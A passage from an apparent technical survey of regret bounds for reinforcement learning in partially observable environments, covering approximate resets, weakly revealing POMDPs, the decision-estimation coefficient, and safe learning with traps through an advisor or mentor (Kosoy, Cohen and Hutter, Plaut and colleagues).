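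To compare two plans, an agent would like to try both from the same state, but it can't deliberately return to a state it can't recognise. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, get around this by making the agent's starting point the same on average. Their agent is never reset, and it acts in a connected POMDP, where some strategy leads from any state to any other with positive probability. To their knowledge, nobody had yet proved even an asymptotic result for this setting.

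Their agent regularly stops what it is doing and acts at random for a while, which they call homing. The longer it does so, the less its current state depends on where it began. A homing strategy of k actions is an ε-approximate reset if, for any two initial beliefs, the expected beliefs after k actions differ by at most ε (summing absolute differences over all states). Each further repetition multiplies this bound by ε, so ten repetitions of a ½-approximate reset bring it below 0.001.

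Purely random actions can fail to reset the agent, even approximately, if the environment is periodic. If two states alternate whatever the agent does, an agent that starts in the first state is back there after 100 actions. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore let the homing strategy include "stay" actions, which the agent counts but doesn't carry out, so the number of real steps is random. In this example, a single homing action that is a "stay" with probability ½ leaves the agent in each state with probability ½. They prove that random actions with such "stays" give an approximate reset in every connected POMDP.

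The algorithm works in phases t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. It repeatedly homes and then takes t random actions. From the results, it estimates the probability of each next observation after each history of up to t steps.
2. It computes the best t-step strategy according to these estimates.
3. It alternates between this strategy and homing for long enough that the time spent on exploration becomes a small share of its life.

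The agent never stops homing, but as t grows, homing takes up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

Let τ be the time the optimal strategy needs, from any initial belief, to bring its average reward within ε of its long-run value, and let K be the number of homing actions that give a ½-approximate reset. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best possible. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in K, log(1/δ) and the numbers of actions and observations, but exponential in τ.

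The number of states does not appear explicitly in this bound, but it can affect the bound through K, because a random walk along a row of S rooms takes about S² steps before its position is nearly independent of where it began. The bound is therefore a finite-time guarantee only for a class that limits both K and τ. The exponential term also grows very quickly. For two actions, two observations, τ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the leading factor in the number of exploratory runs is 4^40/0.1², or about 10^26. The algorithm treats every short history as a separate situation, as it would have to in an arbitrary environment, and does not use what the observations reveal about the state.

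### Telling mixtures of states apart

Suppose a light follows each press of the lock. It is green with probability 60% in the good state and 40% in the bad state, and otherwise red. A single light is weak evidence, but the learner can repeat the same presses. After 300 attempts that begin with the left button, it can judge from the more common colour of the first light whether that press is correct, with an error probability below 0.25%. It then keeps the correct first press and tests each later press in turn the same way. After 6,000 attempts it knows all 20 presses with probability above 95%, whereas without the lights it might need about a million attempts.

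Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition. They arrange the observation probabilities at each step in a matrix O, with one column for each state and one row for each observation. For the lock with lights,

O = [ 0.6  0.4 ]
  [ 0.4  0.6 ]

The POMDP is α-weakly revealing if, at every step, O shrinks no vector to less than α times its length. Equivalently, the smallest of O's S singular values is at least α. Here O shrinks the vector (1, −1), the difference between the two states, to (0.2, −0.2), and it shrinks no vector by a larger factor, so α is 0.2. If the light were right with probability q, α would be 2q − 1.

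α is above zero only if any two mixtures of states with no state in common give different observation probabilities. This can fail even when no two individual states have the same observation probabilities. Suppose there is also a neutral state, in which the light is green with probability 50%. A press that leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability also gives a green light 50% of the time. From the light, the learner can't tell this press from one that always leads to the neutral state, however often it repeats the press.

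Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm called Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE) can learn any such POMDP. The learner acts in episodes of H steps and knows α and the numbers of states S, actions A and observations O. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode's total lies between 0 and H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after k episodes is at most

poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α, log(K/δ)) · √k

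for every k up to the planned number K, where poly stands for a fixed polynomial. No algorithm can improve on the order √k.

OMLE repeats three steps.

1. It considers all α-weakly revealing models of the given size and keeps those for which the log-likelihood of all past episodes is within β of the highest that any model achieves. Apart from logarithms and constants, β is H(S²A + SO), roughly the number of unknown probabilities.
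2. Among the remaining models, it finds the one that promises the highest total reward, together with the policy that achieves it.
3. It follows this policy for one episode and adds the result to its data.

As with UCRL2, the true model probably stays in the set throughout, so the reward predicted by the chosen model is at least the best achievable. The learner can therefore lose reward in an episode only to the extent that this model mispredicts the results of the new policy. The likelihood test ensures that the model is nearly right about earlier policies. The proof has to extend this accuracy to the new policy, and that step depends on α.

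Suppose the learner observes a green light in 55% of attempts. Inverting the matrix gives a probability of 3 · 0.55 − 2 · 0.45 = 0.75 for the good state. If the true frequency is 56%, the correct probability is 0.80. An error of 0.01 in the observation probabilities becomes an error of 0.05 in the state probabilities, because the inversion can magnify errors by a factor of 1/α. Once the model predicts well for a varied enough set of state mixtures, it must also predict well for their combinations. Since there are only S states, new policies can't keep producing mixtures that earlier policies left untested.

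Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues construct α-weakly revealing POMDPs for which any algorithm needs at least on the order of min{ 1/(αH), A^(H−1) } samples. The lock shows the same pattern. If the light is right 51% of the time, the simple method above needs 600,000 attempts. At 50.5% it needs 2.4 million, and the learner would need fewer attempts if it ignored the lights and tried every sequence.

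If one observation isn't enough to distinguish the mixtures, the next m observations together may be. A version of OMLE then finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in A^m and the other quantities. A lower bound of order A^(m−1) shows that the exponential dependence on m is necessary. This version takes random actions in part of each episode to gather information, so its regret is linear. A learner that explores first and then commits to the best policy it has found can reduce the regret to order K^(2/3).

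These results bound the number of episodes but not the computation between them. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when all the probabilities are known, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. OMLE also has to search over models. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) gives an algorithm that takes quasi-polynomial time under a closely related condition. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

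### What an episode takes for granted

Most bounds for learning POMDPs assume episodes of H steps, after which the environment resets to a state drawn from the same initial distribution, whatever the agent has done. This rules out traps, because the agent can lose at most H units of reward from any one mistake.

HeavenHell becomes easy under this assumption. If episodes last 100 steps, an agent that chooses wrongly spends the rest of the first episode in hell. It then starts again knowing which action leads to heaven, so its regret never exceeds 100.

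Even-Dar and colleagues assume connectedness instead, and they acknowledge that in a disconnected POMDP an agent could at best hope for the optimal average reward of one connected part. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar also do without episodes. Their Thompson sampling agent knows the observation probabilities and has to learn only the transitions. If there are finitely many candidate models, its regret is of order log T. Liu and colleagues object that such guarantees assume either that the models are sufficiently different from one another or that the agent succeeds in estimating its belief and the transitions, which is a large part of the difficulty.

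### The price of information

The lock with lights is easier than the lock without them because the learner gets more information for the reward it gives up. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) measure this trade-off for bandits, MDPs and POMDPs in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a decision π, such as a policy for a whole episode. The environment M then draws a reward and an observation from a distribution M(π). The rounds are independent, so this framework also includes a reset.

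Let f(M, π) be the expected reward of decision π in environment M, and let π_M be the best decision for M. Let M̄ be the learner's current guess about the environment. The decision-estimation coefficient for this guess is

dec(λ, M̄) = min over p, max over M, of E[ f(M, π_M) − f(M, π) − λ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

The learner chooses the probability distribution p from which it draws π, and an adversary then chooses M from the class. The first two terms give the reward the learner loses. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes, where P and Q are their probabilities in the two models. It is 0 if M and the guess assign the same probability to every outcome and 2 if they have no outcome in common. λ sets how much reward the learner will give up for a unit of information. The coefficient is large if, whatever the learner does, some environment makes it lose a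 lot of reward while it sees little that contradicts its guess.

We can calculate the coefficient for OnlyOne with N actions, starting from the guess that no action gives a reward. If action i is the right one, the learner chooses it with probability p_i and loses 1 − p_i on average. The outcome contradicts the guess only if the learner chooses i, and D² is then 2. The adversary makes the least likely action the right one, so the learner should choose all actions with probability 1/N, which gives

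dec = 1 − 1/N − 2λ/N

This coefficient falls to zero at λ = (N − 1)/2, which is the average number of errors the best agent makes in OnlyOne. (The bounds below use guesses that are averages of environments in the class, but this changes only the constants.) The lock without lights is the same problem with N = A^H, so with two buttons and 20 presses the coefficient stays positive until λ is about half a million.

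The coefficient also yields an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, the learner estimates M̄ from its data, finds the distribution p that solves the game, and draws its decision from p. By definition, its expected loss is at most the coefficient plus λ times the squared distance between the truth and its estimate. If we write dec(λ) for the coefficient under the worst guess and Est for the total of these squared distances, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms of T,

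regret ≤ min over λ of max{ dec(λ) · T, λ · Est }

regret ≥ min over λ of max{ dec(λ) · T, λ }

For a finite class, Est is at most about the logarithm of the number of models. In OnlyOne, the lower bound is of order N and the upper bound is of order N · log N. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* stresses that the coefficient both limits what any algorithm can achieve and determines how much a good algorithm explores.

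The 2021 lower bound had two restrictions. It counted only environments whose rewards were close to those of the guess, and it required the guess to belong to the class, while the upper bound also allowed guesses that were averages of environments in the class. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023) remove both restrictions in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. They replace the penalty λ · D² with a strict limit, so the adversary may choose only environments whose expected D² is at most ε². Both regret bounds are then of order T times the new coefficient and differ only in ε, which is about √(1/T) in the lower bound and √(Est/T) in the upper bound.

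This factor can matter in a linear bandit, where the expected reward is a linear function of the decision with d unknown parameters. The coefficient gives a lower bound of about d/ε² rounds to come within ε of the best decision, but the learner actually needs about d²/ε². With 100 unknown parameters, the bound is too small by a factor of 100, because it accounts for the rounds needed to explore but not for those needed to estimate many quantities at once.

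*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds a second quantity, the fractional covering number, which measures how hard it is to identify a near-optimal decision. Adding it closes the gap up to polynomial factors for convex classes. A class is convex if, for any two of its environments, it also contains every environment that chooses between them by a coin toss in each round, whatever the coin's bias. Finite lists of different environments are not convex. Neither is the class of MDPs with a given set of states, because choosing between two MDPs by a hidden coin toss generally produces a POMDP. For bandits of any structure, the paper determines exactly which classes are learnable in finite time, although its upper and lower bounds can differ exponentially.

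### Choosing what to remember

We can also look for a summary of the history that works as a state. Suppose two rooms look identical and a door between them always works. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 in one room and 0 in the other. The latest observation can't serve as the state, but if the agent tracks whether it has used the door an even or an odd number of times, the environment becomes an MDP with two states.

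*Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues, 2013) gives the agent a list of such maps from histories to states, at least one of which produces an MDP. The agent doesn't know which one, and it gets no resets. It applies a variant of UCRL2 to the states that a map defines. If the map produces an MDP, the UCRL2 bound limits how far the agent's reward can fall below the reward predicted using the map, so a larger shortfall disproves the map. A wrong map does no harm as long as the agent receives the predicted reward.

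The resulting regret is of order T^(2/3), the rate that Leike and colleagues cited for countable families. The exponent comes from testing the maps before choosing one. After n steps, the agent knows a map's average reward to within about 1/√n. If it then relies on the map that looks best for T steps, it may lose about T/√n. The total loss, about n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper from 2013 by the same researchers, reduces the regret to order √T for a finite list of maps.

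These guarantees require one of the maps to be exactly right, and many POMDPs have no finite map that is. Suppose a hidden state changes occasionally, and the agent's only evidence about it is a light that is right 60% of the time. The agent's belief depends on every reading of the light it has seen. The last ten readings are a reasonable summary with 1,024 possible values, but using them as the state doesn't make the environment an MDP.

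*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2022) proves a bound for summaries of this kind. The agent updates an "agent state" after every step and estimates the value of each action in each agent state, using an optimistic form of Q-learning, a method that doesn't model the environment. The bound holds in any environment. The time the agent needs is polynomial in the number of agent states and in the time needed to evaluate the policies it competes with, and it doesn't depend on how complex the environment is.

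This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because the benchmark is weaker. The agent competes only with policies whose average reward becomes apparent within a limited time. In HeavenHell, a policy that earns 1 per step from the beginning earns nothing if it takes over in hell, however long it runs, so it isn't part of the benchmark. The agent may also keep losing a fixed amount of reward per step forever. This loss is at most proportional to the distortion, which is roughly how much the value of an action can vary among histories that share an agent state. If the last ten lights capture nearly everything that matters, the distortion is small. In the bit-string class, histories that share an agent state can require opposite actions, so the distortion is large and the bound is of little use.

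### Rewards that leave no trace

So far the agent has always observed its rewards, even when it couldn't observe the state. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that learning can be impossible when the agent can't observe its rewards, even if every mistake can be undone at the next step. In Kosoy's example, the agent chooses between two actions at every step and always receives the same observation. In one environment, the first action leads to a state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0. In the other environment, the actions are swapped.

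As in HeavenHell, the regrets in the two environments add up to m for any policy, so at least one of them is m/2 or more. But here the agent never learns anything about which environment it is in, while in HeavenHell it finds out one step too late.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the observations doesn't change the expected reward of any policy, but it does change regret. If the two environments are equally likely, the replacement is ½ at every step for every policy, so regret becomes zero, even though an agent that knew the true environment would earn 1 per step.

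Kosoy argues that the example goes wrong because it assigns different rewards to states that no experiment could tell apart. She instead defines reward in terms of what the agent could observe, using instrumental states, each of which specifies the probabilities of all future observations for every possible course of action. An instrumental reward function assigns a reward to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the corresponding average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish a mixture from a lottery over its components. Kosoy proves that a function on instrumental states meets these conditions exactly when some experiment that is certain to end gives an unbiased estimate of the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

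The experiment can reduce the agent's reward. Kosoy describes an agent that uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To do well, the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned while it was open.

Her regret bound covers the case where the agent observes the state but doesn't know what it is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but has to find out which metal is heavier. The agent alternates between Thompson sampling and carrying out the experiment. With values normalised to lie between 0 and 1, its regret averaged over the prior is, as the discount factor γ approaches 1, at most a constant times the cube root of

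(τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))

Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment, and D₁ and D₂ are two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are. The quantity τ is the largest span, as defined in the previous section, of any environment in the class. If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as a lifetime of T steps, the loss per step is about T^(−1/3) and the total loss is about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

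Kosoy left extending the theorem to hidden states for later work. The theorem also requires τ to be finite, which excludes traps. She points out that the agent's destruction is usually a trap, so the bound doesn't cover a bodyguard robot deciding whether to block a bullet with its body.

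## Environments with traps and someone to ask: regret bounds through an advisor

An agent that learns only from its own trials can't find out where the traps are without entering them. If the class of environments includes traps, the agent needs another source of information, which in the results below is an advisor who can choose an action for the agent. The advisor must avoid traps but may otherwise act quite badly. With such an advisor, an agent can have a finite-time regret bound even in HeavenHell.

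### The step that HeavenHell was missing

In HeavenHell, an unaided agent has to choose action 1 with the same probability in both environments. Suppose the agent can let an advisor who knows where heaven is make this choice. The advisor takes action 1 in μ1 and action 0 in μ0, so the regret is zero in both. The agent also learns which environment it is in from the advisor's choice.

With an advisor this good, the agent could delegate every step without learning anything. Learning helps if the advisor is safe but mediocre. Suppose a machine's left button always gives a reward of ½. In the generous environment, the right button always gives 1. In the fragile environment, it breaks the machine for good. The advisor knows which environment this is, and it never presses right in the fragile one and does so only 10% of the time in the generous one. In the generous environment, an agent that always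 delegates averages 0.55 per step, which is 0.45 less than it would get by always pressing right, so its regret grows linearly. To do better, it has to learn from the advisor that the right button is safe and then press it more often than the advisor does.

### Delegating only when an action might be fatal

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm that does this for a finite list of finite MDPs. She calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

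- It takes only safe actions, meaning those that lose no value in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.
- With probability above ε, it takes an action that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

The advisor in the example is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. Pressing left counts as safe in the generous environment because the agent can switch to the right button at any later step.

The agent knows the reward of each state and has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes the transition probabilities of an MDP and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must be ε-sane under every hypothesis. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to each hypothesis.

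1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis and adopts an optimal policy for it, as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take this action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its posterior on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's choice.
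4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it drew, it takes any action that passes the check for the rest of the interval, and delegates when none does.

For the machine with the two environments, let η be 0.01. When the agent draws the fragile environment, it presses left without delegating, because the advisor would sometimes press left in either environment. When it draws the generous environment, it would press right, but the advisor would never press right in the fragile environment, so the agent delegates.

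If the environment is generous, the advisor takes about ten delegations on average to press right. That press rules out the fragile environment, and from then on the agent presses right itself. If the environment is fragile, the advisor always presses left, and each press multiplies the odds of the generous environment by 0.9. After 44 delegations, the probability of the generous environment is below 1%, so the agent discards it and never delegates again.

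In the generous environment, there is a chance of just under 1% that the advisor presses left 44 times in a row. The agent then discards the true environment and settles for ½ forever. A smaller η would make this less likely, but the agent would delegate more.

### The bound and the number of delegations

With values normalised to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis on the list is below

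C · ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1) )^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. t̄ is how fast the optimal value can change with γ, averaged over the hypotheses. It measures how much reward the agent can lose from a mistake that isn't fatal, much like the span in the bounds for MDPs.

The regret comes from four sources, each with its own term in the proof (constants omitted):

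- The agent may discard the true hypothesis, which costs about ηN.
- It may change its plan at the start of each interval and need time to recover, which costs t̄/T.
- It may follow the policy of a wrong hypothesis, which costs √((1−γ) · T · ln N / η).
- It may delegate to an advisor who chooses badly, which costs (1−γ) · T · (ln N / η²) · (1/ε + A).

If η shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4). Because η and T depend on γ, the agent has to know γ before it starts. If we treat 1/(1−γ) as the agent's lifetime, the total loss grows like the lifetime to the power ¾, which is faster than the square-root growth that UCRL2 achieves in environments without traps.

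The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the lifetime, because the agent delegates only when it can learn something. When it wants to take an action that fails the check, the hypothesis it drew has probability at least η, and under this hypothesis the advisor takes the action with probability above ε. Under some other hypothesis, also with probability at least η, the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore provides information of at least order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). For the machine, this estimate gives about 700 delegations, while the actual maximum was 44.

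The threshold η is needed here because it sets a minimum for the information gained from each delegation. It also means that the agent may take an action that still has a small chance of being fatal.

For ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 4, the regret bound is informative only when the lifetime exceeds 138 million steps, even if C is 1. With a lifetime of 10^12 steps, the agent loses at most about 11% of the maximum reward and delegates on the order of 380,000 times, or once every 2.6 million steps. N accounts for much of the size of these numbers. The theorem first bounds the average regret over the list of hypotheses, and Kosoy then adds an extra factor of N to cover the worst case.

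An advisor doesn't remove the need to limit the class of environments. In the bit-string class, an agent that delegates q of its m steps still has to guess on the others, so its regret over random strings averages (m − q)/2. No agent can therefore keep both its regret and its number of delegations sublinear in every environment in the class, even with a perfect advisor and no traps.

### Assuming the worst

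Kosoy's agent works with a finite list of environments, while Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow any countable class of environments that may depend on the whole history. They call the advisor a mentor, and their only assumption about the mentor's policy is that it belongs to a countable set that the agent considers. They also assume that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive number.

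Their agent ranks its models by posterior probability and selects from the top until the combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. For each policy, it computes the lowest value under any of the selected models, and it prefers the policy for which this value is highest. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent instead chose the most favourable model.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it relies on the mentor for exploration. At each step, it samples a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. In HeavenHell with equal prior weights and β = 0.95, the agent needs both models to cover 95% of the weight. Each first action leads to hell in one of them,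 so its worst-case value is 0 and the agent defers.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the pessimistic policy's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any positive margin, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They give no rate for either result. They write that they know of no finite performance bounds for general environments other than bounds on prediction error.

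The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's own history, so the guarantee holds trivially once the agent is in hell. A separate theorem has to keep the agent out. For an event E that the agent's models are rich enough to describe, the following holds with probability at least 1 − (1−β)/(c·w(μ)):

if E has never happened, the agent will not be the first to cause it

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof uses a second environment μ_E that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever, and c is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. Both environments predict the same observations until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at c until then. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore remains among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers.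 A dogmatic prior uses the same kind of environment to lock an agent into a bad policy. Here it protects the agent from unprecedented disasters, but it also stops the agent from being the first to try something harmless.

This safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to define in advance which events are bad. But calculating it requires w(μ), which we don't know in an infinite class. If c and w(μ) are both 1/1,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10^(−8) of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true environment has a larger weight when the agent takes over. If this raised w(μ) to ½, β would only need to be within 5 × 10^(−6) of 1. For a finite list of N equally weighted models that includes both μ and μ_E, the chance of failure is at most N(1−β), which is a finite-time guarantee of safety, though still not of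 reward.

### Judging by similar situations

Both of these agents maintain probabilities over complete models of the environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead lets the agent apply what the mentor does in one situation to similar ones. Each situation is described by n numbers, and similarity is measured by ordinary distance. At each step the agent sees a situation x and takes an action, which has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes this chance and learns only by asking the mentor, who then shows what they would do in x.

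Their main assumption, local generalization, is that for any two situations x and x′,

| chance of survival in x with the mentor's action for x − chance of survival in x with the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

So an action that the mentor has shown to be good in x′ is nearly as good as the mentor's own choice in a nearby x.

But similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. Suppose the situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. With L = 1, the risky action causes catastrophe with an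 average probability of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It therefore guesses on at least 900,000 steps and is wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

This example works because the mentor's policy could be any of the 2^10,000 possible patterns. The remaining assumption limits the patterns by requiring that the agent know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension d. This dimension is the size of the largest set of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor presses right exactly when a dial shows more than some value, but doesn't know the value. Then d is 1, because no policy in the class presses right at a low reading and left at a higher one.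 In the example with sections, d is 10,000, and the general proof increases the number of sections as T grows.

With a finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues' proof also needs the situations to be spread out. An adversary who chooses each reading of the dial could always pick one in the middle of the still-undecided range and make a deterministic predictor wrong every time. They therefore assume that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. For an adversary who may choose situations freely, they instead assume a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of wrong predictions that an adversary can force on the best predictor. For the dial, it is infinite. They show that the agent can also succeed against such an adversary in some classes with a finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension,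 but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

Under these conditions, the algorithm's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that goes to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this excess is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give an excess risk of 1% and 100,000 queries. The total risk can shrink over a longer life because the agent knows T and uses a more cautious rule for when to ask if T is larger.

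### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Because an agent could survive by doing nothing useful, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to an MDP with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They measure regret against the total reward of a mentor who starts in the same state and follows its own trajectory. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent hell, the agent's regret is nearly T. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state, which must differ by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the measure of distance. In one of their examples, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on X-rays usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rises abruptly at 3 mm, size in millimetres is the wrong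 measure, and the two spots should count as far apart.

The agent combines a predictor with a check for unfamiliar states.

1. The predictor guesses which action the mentor would take. It learns from queries that the agent makes at randomly chosen steps, about k of them in total.
2. The agent searches its stored examples for the nearest state in which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none within a distance r, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it as a new example. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

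The predictor limits how often the agent makes a mistake, and the check limits how much harm one mistake can do. With r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the bounds for two actions are of order

regret: L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[diameterⁿ])

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two states that the agent visits.

With n = 1 and T = 10^8, and ignoring L and the factors in brackets, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. In each case, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within r = 0.0001, so the mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.0001. Together, the mistakes have at most about a 1% chance of putting the agent on a different course from the mentor. Even if a different course leads to hell and loses all 10^8 units of reward, the expected loss is at most about a million units,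 or 1% of the total. The agent also asks about a million times, or in 1% of its steps. The 100 mistakes directly change the reward by at most 100 units, so similar states don't need to have similar rewards.

HeavenHell is easy for this agent too. On its first step it has no stored examples, so it asks.

The bounds worsen quickly as n grows, because the number of examples needed to cover a space increases exponentially with its dimension. For n = 10, they are of order T^(21/22). Ignoring constants, this is 43% of T at T = 10^8 and falls to 1% only at T = 10^44. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts. They also note that the agent must be able to measure distances between states perfectly, which in practice would mean recognising every unfamiliar situation.

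### What the advisor has to get right

One may object that these theorems only move the problem to the advisor, who must already have the knowledge of traps that the agent lacks. Kosoy accepts that no algorithm can avoid traps without prior knowledge, but replies that for any task a person can do, somebody already has this knowledge. It is often partly intuitive and hard to write down, and asking can transfer it to the agent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application. Neither reply helps with a task whose traps nobody knows.

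How much the advisor needs to know depends on whether the agent is meant to surpass it. Kosoy's agent approaches optimal reward even if the advisor rarely acts well. An advisor that takes the best action 10% of the time would complete a sequence of 20 best actions with probability 10^(−20), but the agent can learn about each action separately, then carry out the whole sequence. It may therefore reach states that the advisor almost never visits, and Kosoy's conditions require the advisor to be safe there too. The agent of Plaut and colleagues (2025) learns only to imitate its mentor, so it has no guarantee of surpassing it. But it is likely to stay in states the mentor would visit, where the mentor's judgement is presumably best.

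The pessimistic agent can surpass its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

If the advisor makes a mistake, all of these agents may copy it, because they treat the advisor's choices as evidence of what is acceptable. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of destroying the machine each time it is taken, so an ε-sane advisor would never take it. The advisor takes it once by accident, and nothing happens. Kosoy's agent then rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor avoids this action, including the true one. If the action is optimal under a remaining hypothesis, the agent can take it without asking, and will destroy the machine after about 100 uses on average. Her theorem doesn't cover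 this case, because the advisor was not ε-sane.

The other guarantees still hold after a mistake, but they are weaker. Once the mentor has caused an event, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. The bounds of Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who makes the same mistakes. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step, its chance of surviving a million steps is only 37%, and these bounds guarantee only that the agent's chance is not far below that.

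### Learning about traps without an advisor

Kosoy has also sketched a way for an agent to find more safe actions on its own. Each hypothesis specifies a set of safe actions for each state, including at least one optimal action. The agent starts with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis and tries them at random. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, which may leave more actions that are safe under all the rest. It adds these and continues until it has enough safe actions for an optimal policy or can make no more progress.

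In HeavenHell, this agent can't start, because neither first action is safe under both hypotheses. If we add the looking action, which shows where heaven is, the agent looks and then knows what to do. According to Kosoy, a program can check in polynomial time whether this method will succeed for a given list of hypotheses. By contrast, deciding whether any method at all can learn a given class with traps is NP-hard.

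She proposes applying the same idea to mistakes that are very damaging but not permanent, which she calls quasi-traps. Suppose one of the ten rooms in the earlier example has a pit, and climbing out takes a million steps. The diameter rises from 20 to at least a million. UCRL2's regret bound is proportional to the diameter, so the agent must take more than two billion times as many steps before the bound is informative. The pit alone weakens the bound this much, even if the agent could easily learn to avoid it.

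An ε-sane advisor doesn't solve this problem. Its actions need to be safe only in the limit as γ approaches 1, where losing a million steps doesn't matter, so the advisor may walk into the pit. Kosoy's bound accounts for the lost steps through t̄ instead. If t̄ is about a million, the bound is uninformative in the earlier ten-hypothesis example until the lifetime reaches nearly 3 × 10^13 steps.

An agent that treated the pit as a trap could study it from a safe distance first. Kosoy summarises the approach as being optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only with great loss. She expects it to lead to bounds that depend on how common serious mistakes are near the optimal course, rather than on the worst mistake possible anywhere, but this is a proposal and has not been proved. She also considers an agent that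 relies on only some of its hypotheses and later discovers that the truth was not among them. That agent might already have fallen into one trap, but it should still try to avoid the others.

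## Environments described only in part: regret when the true environment is not in the class

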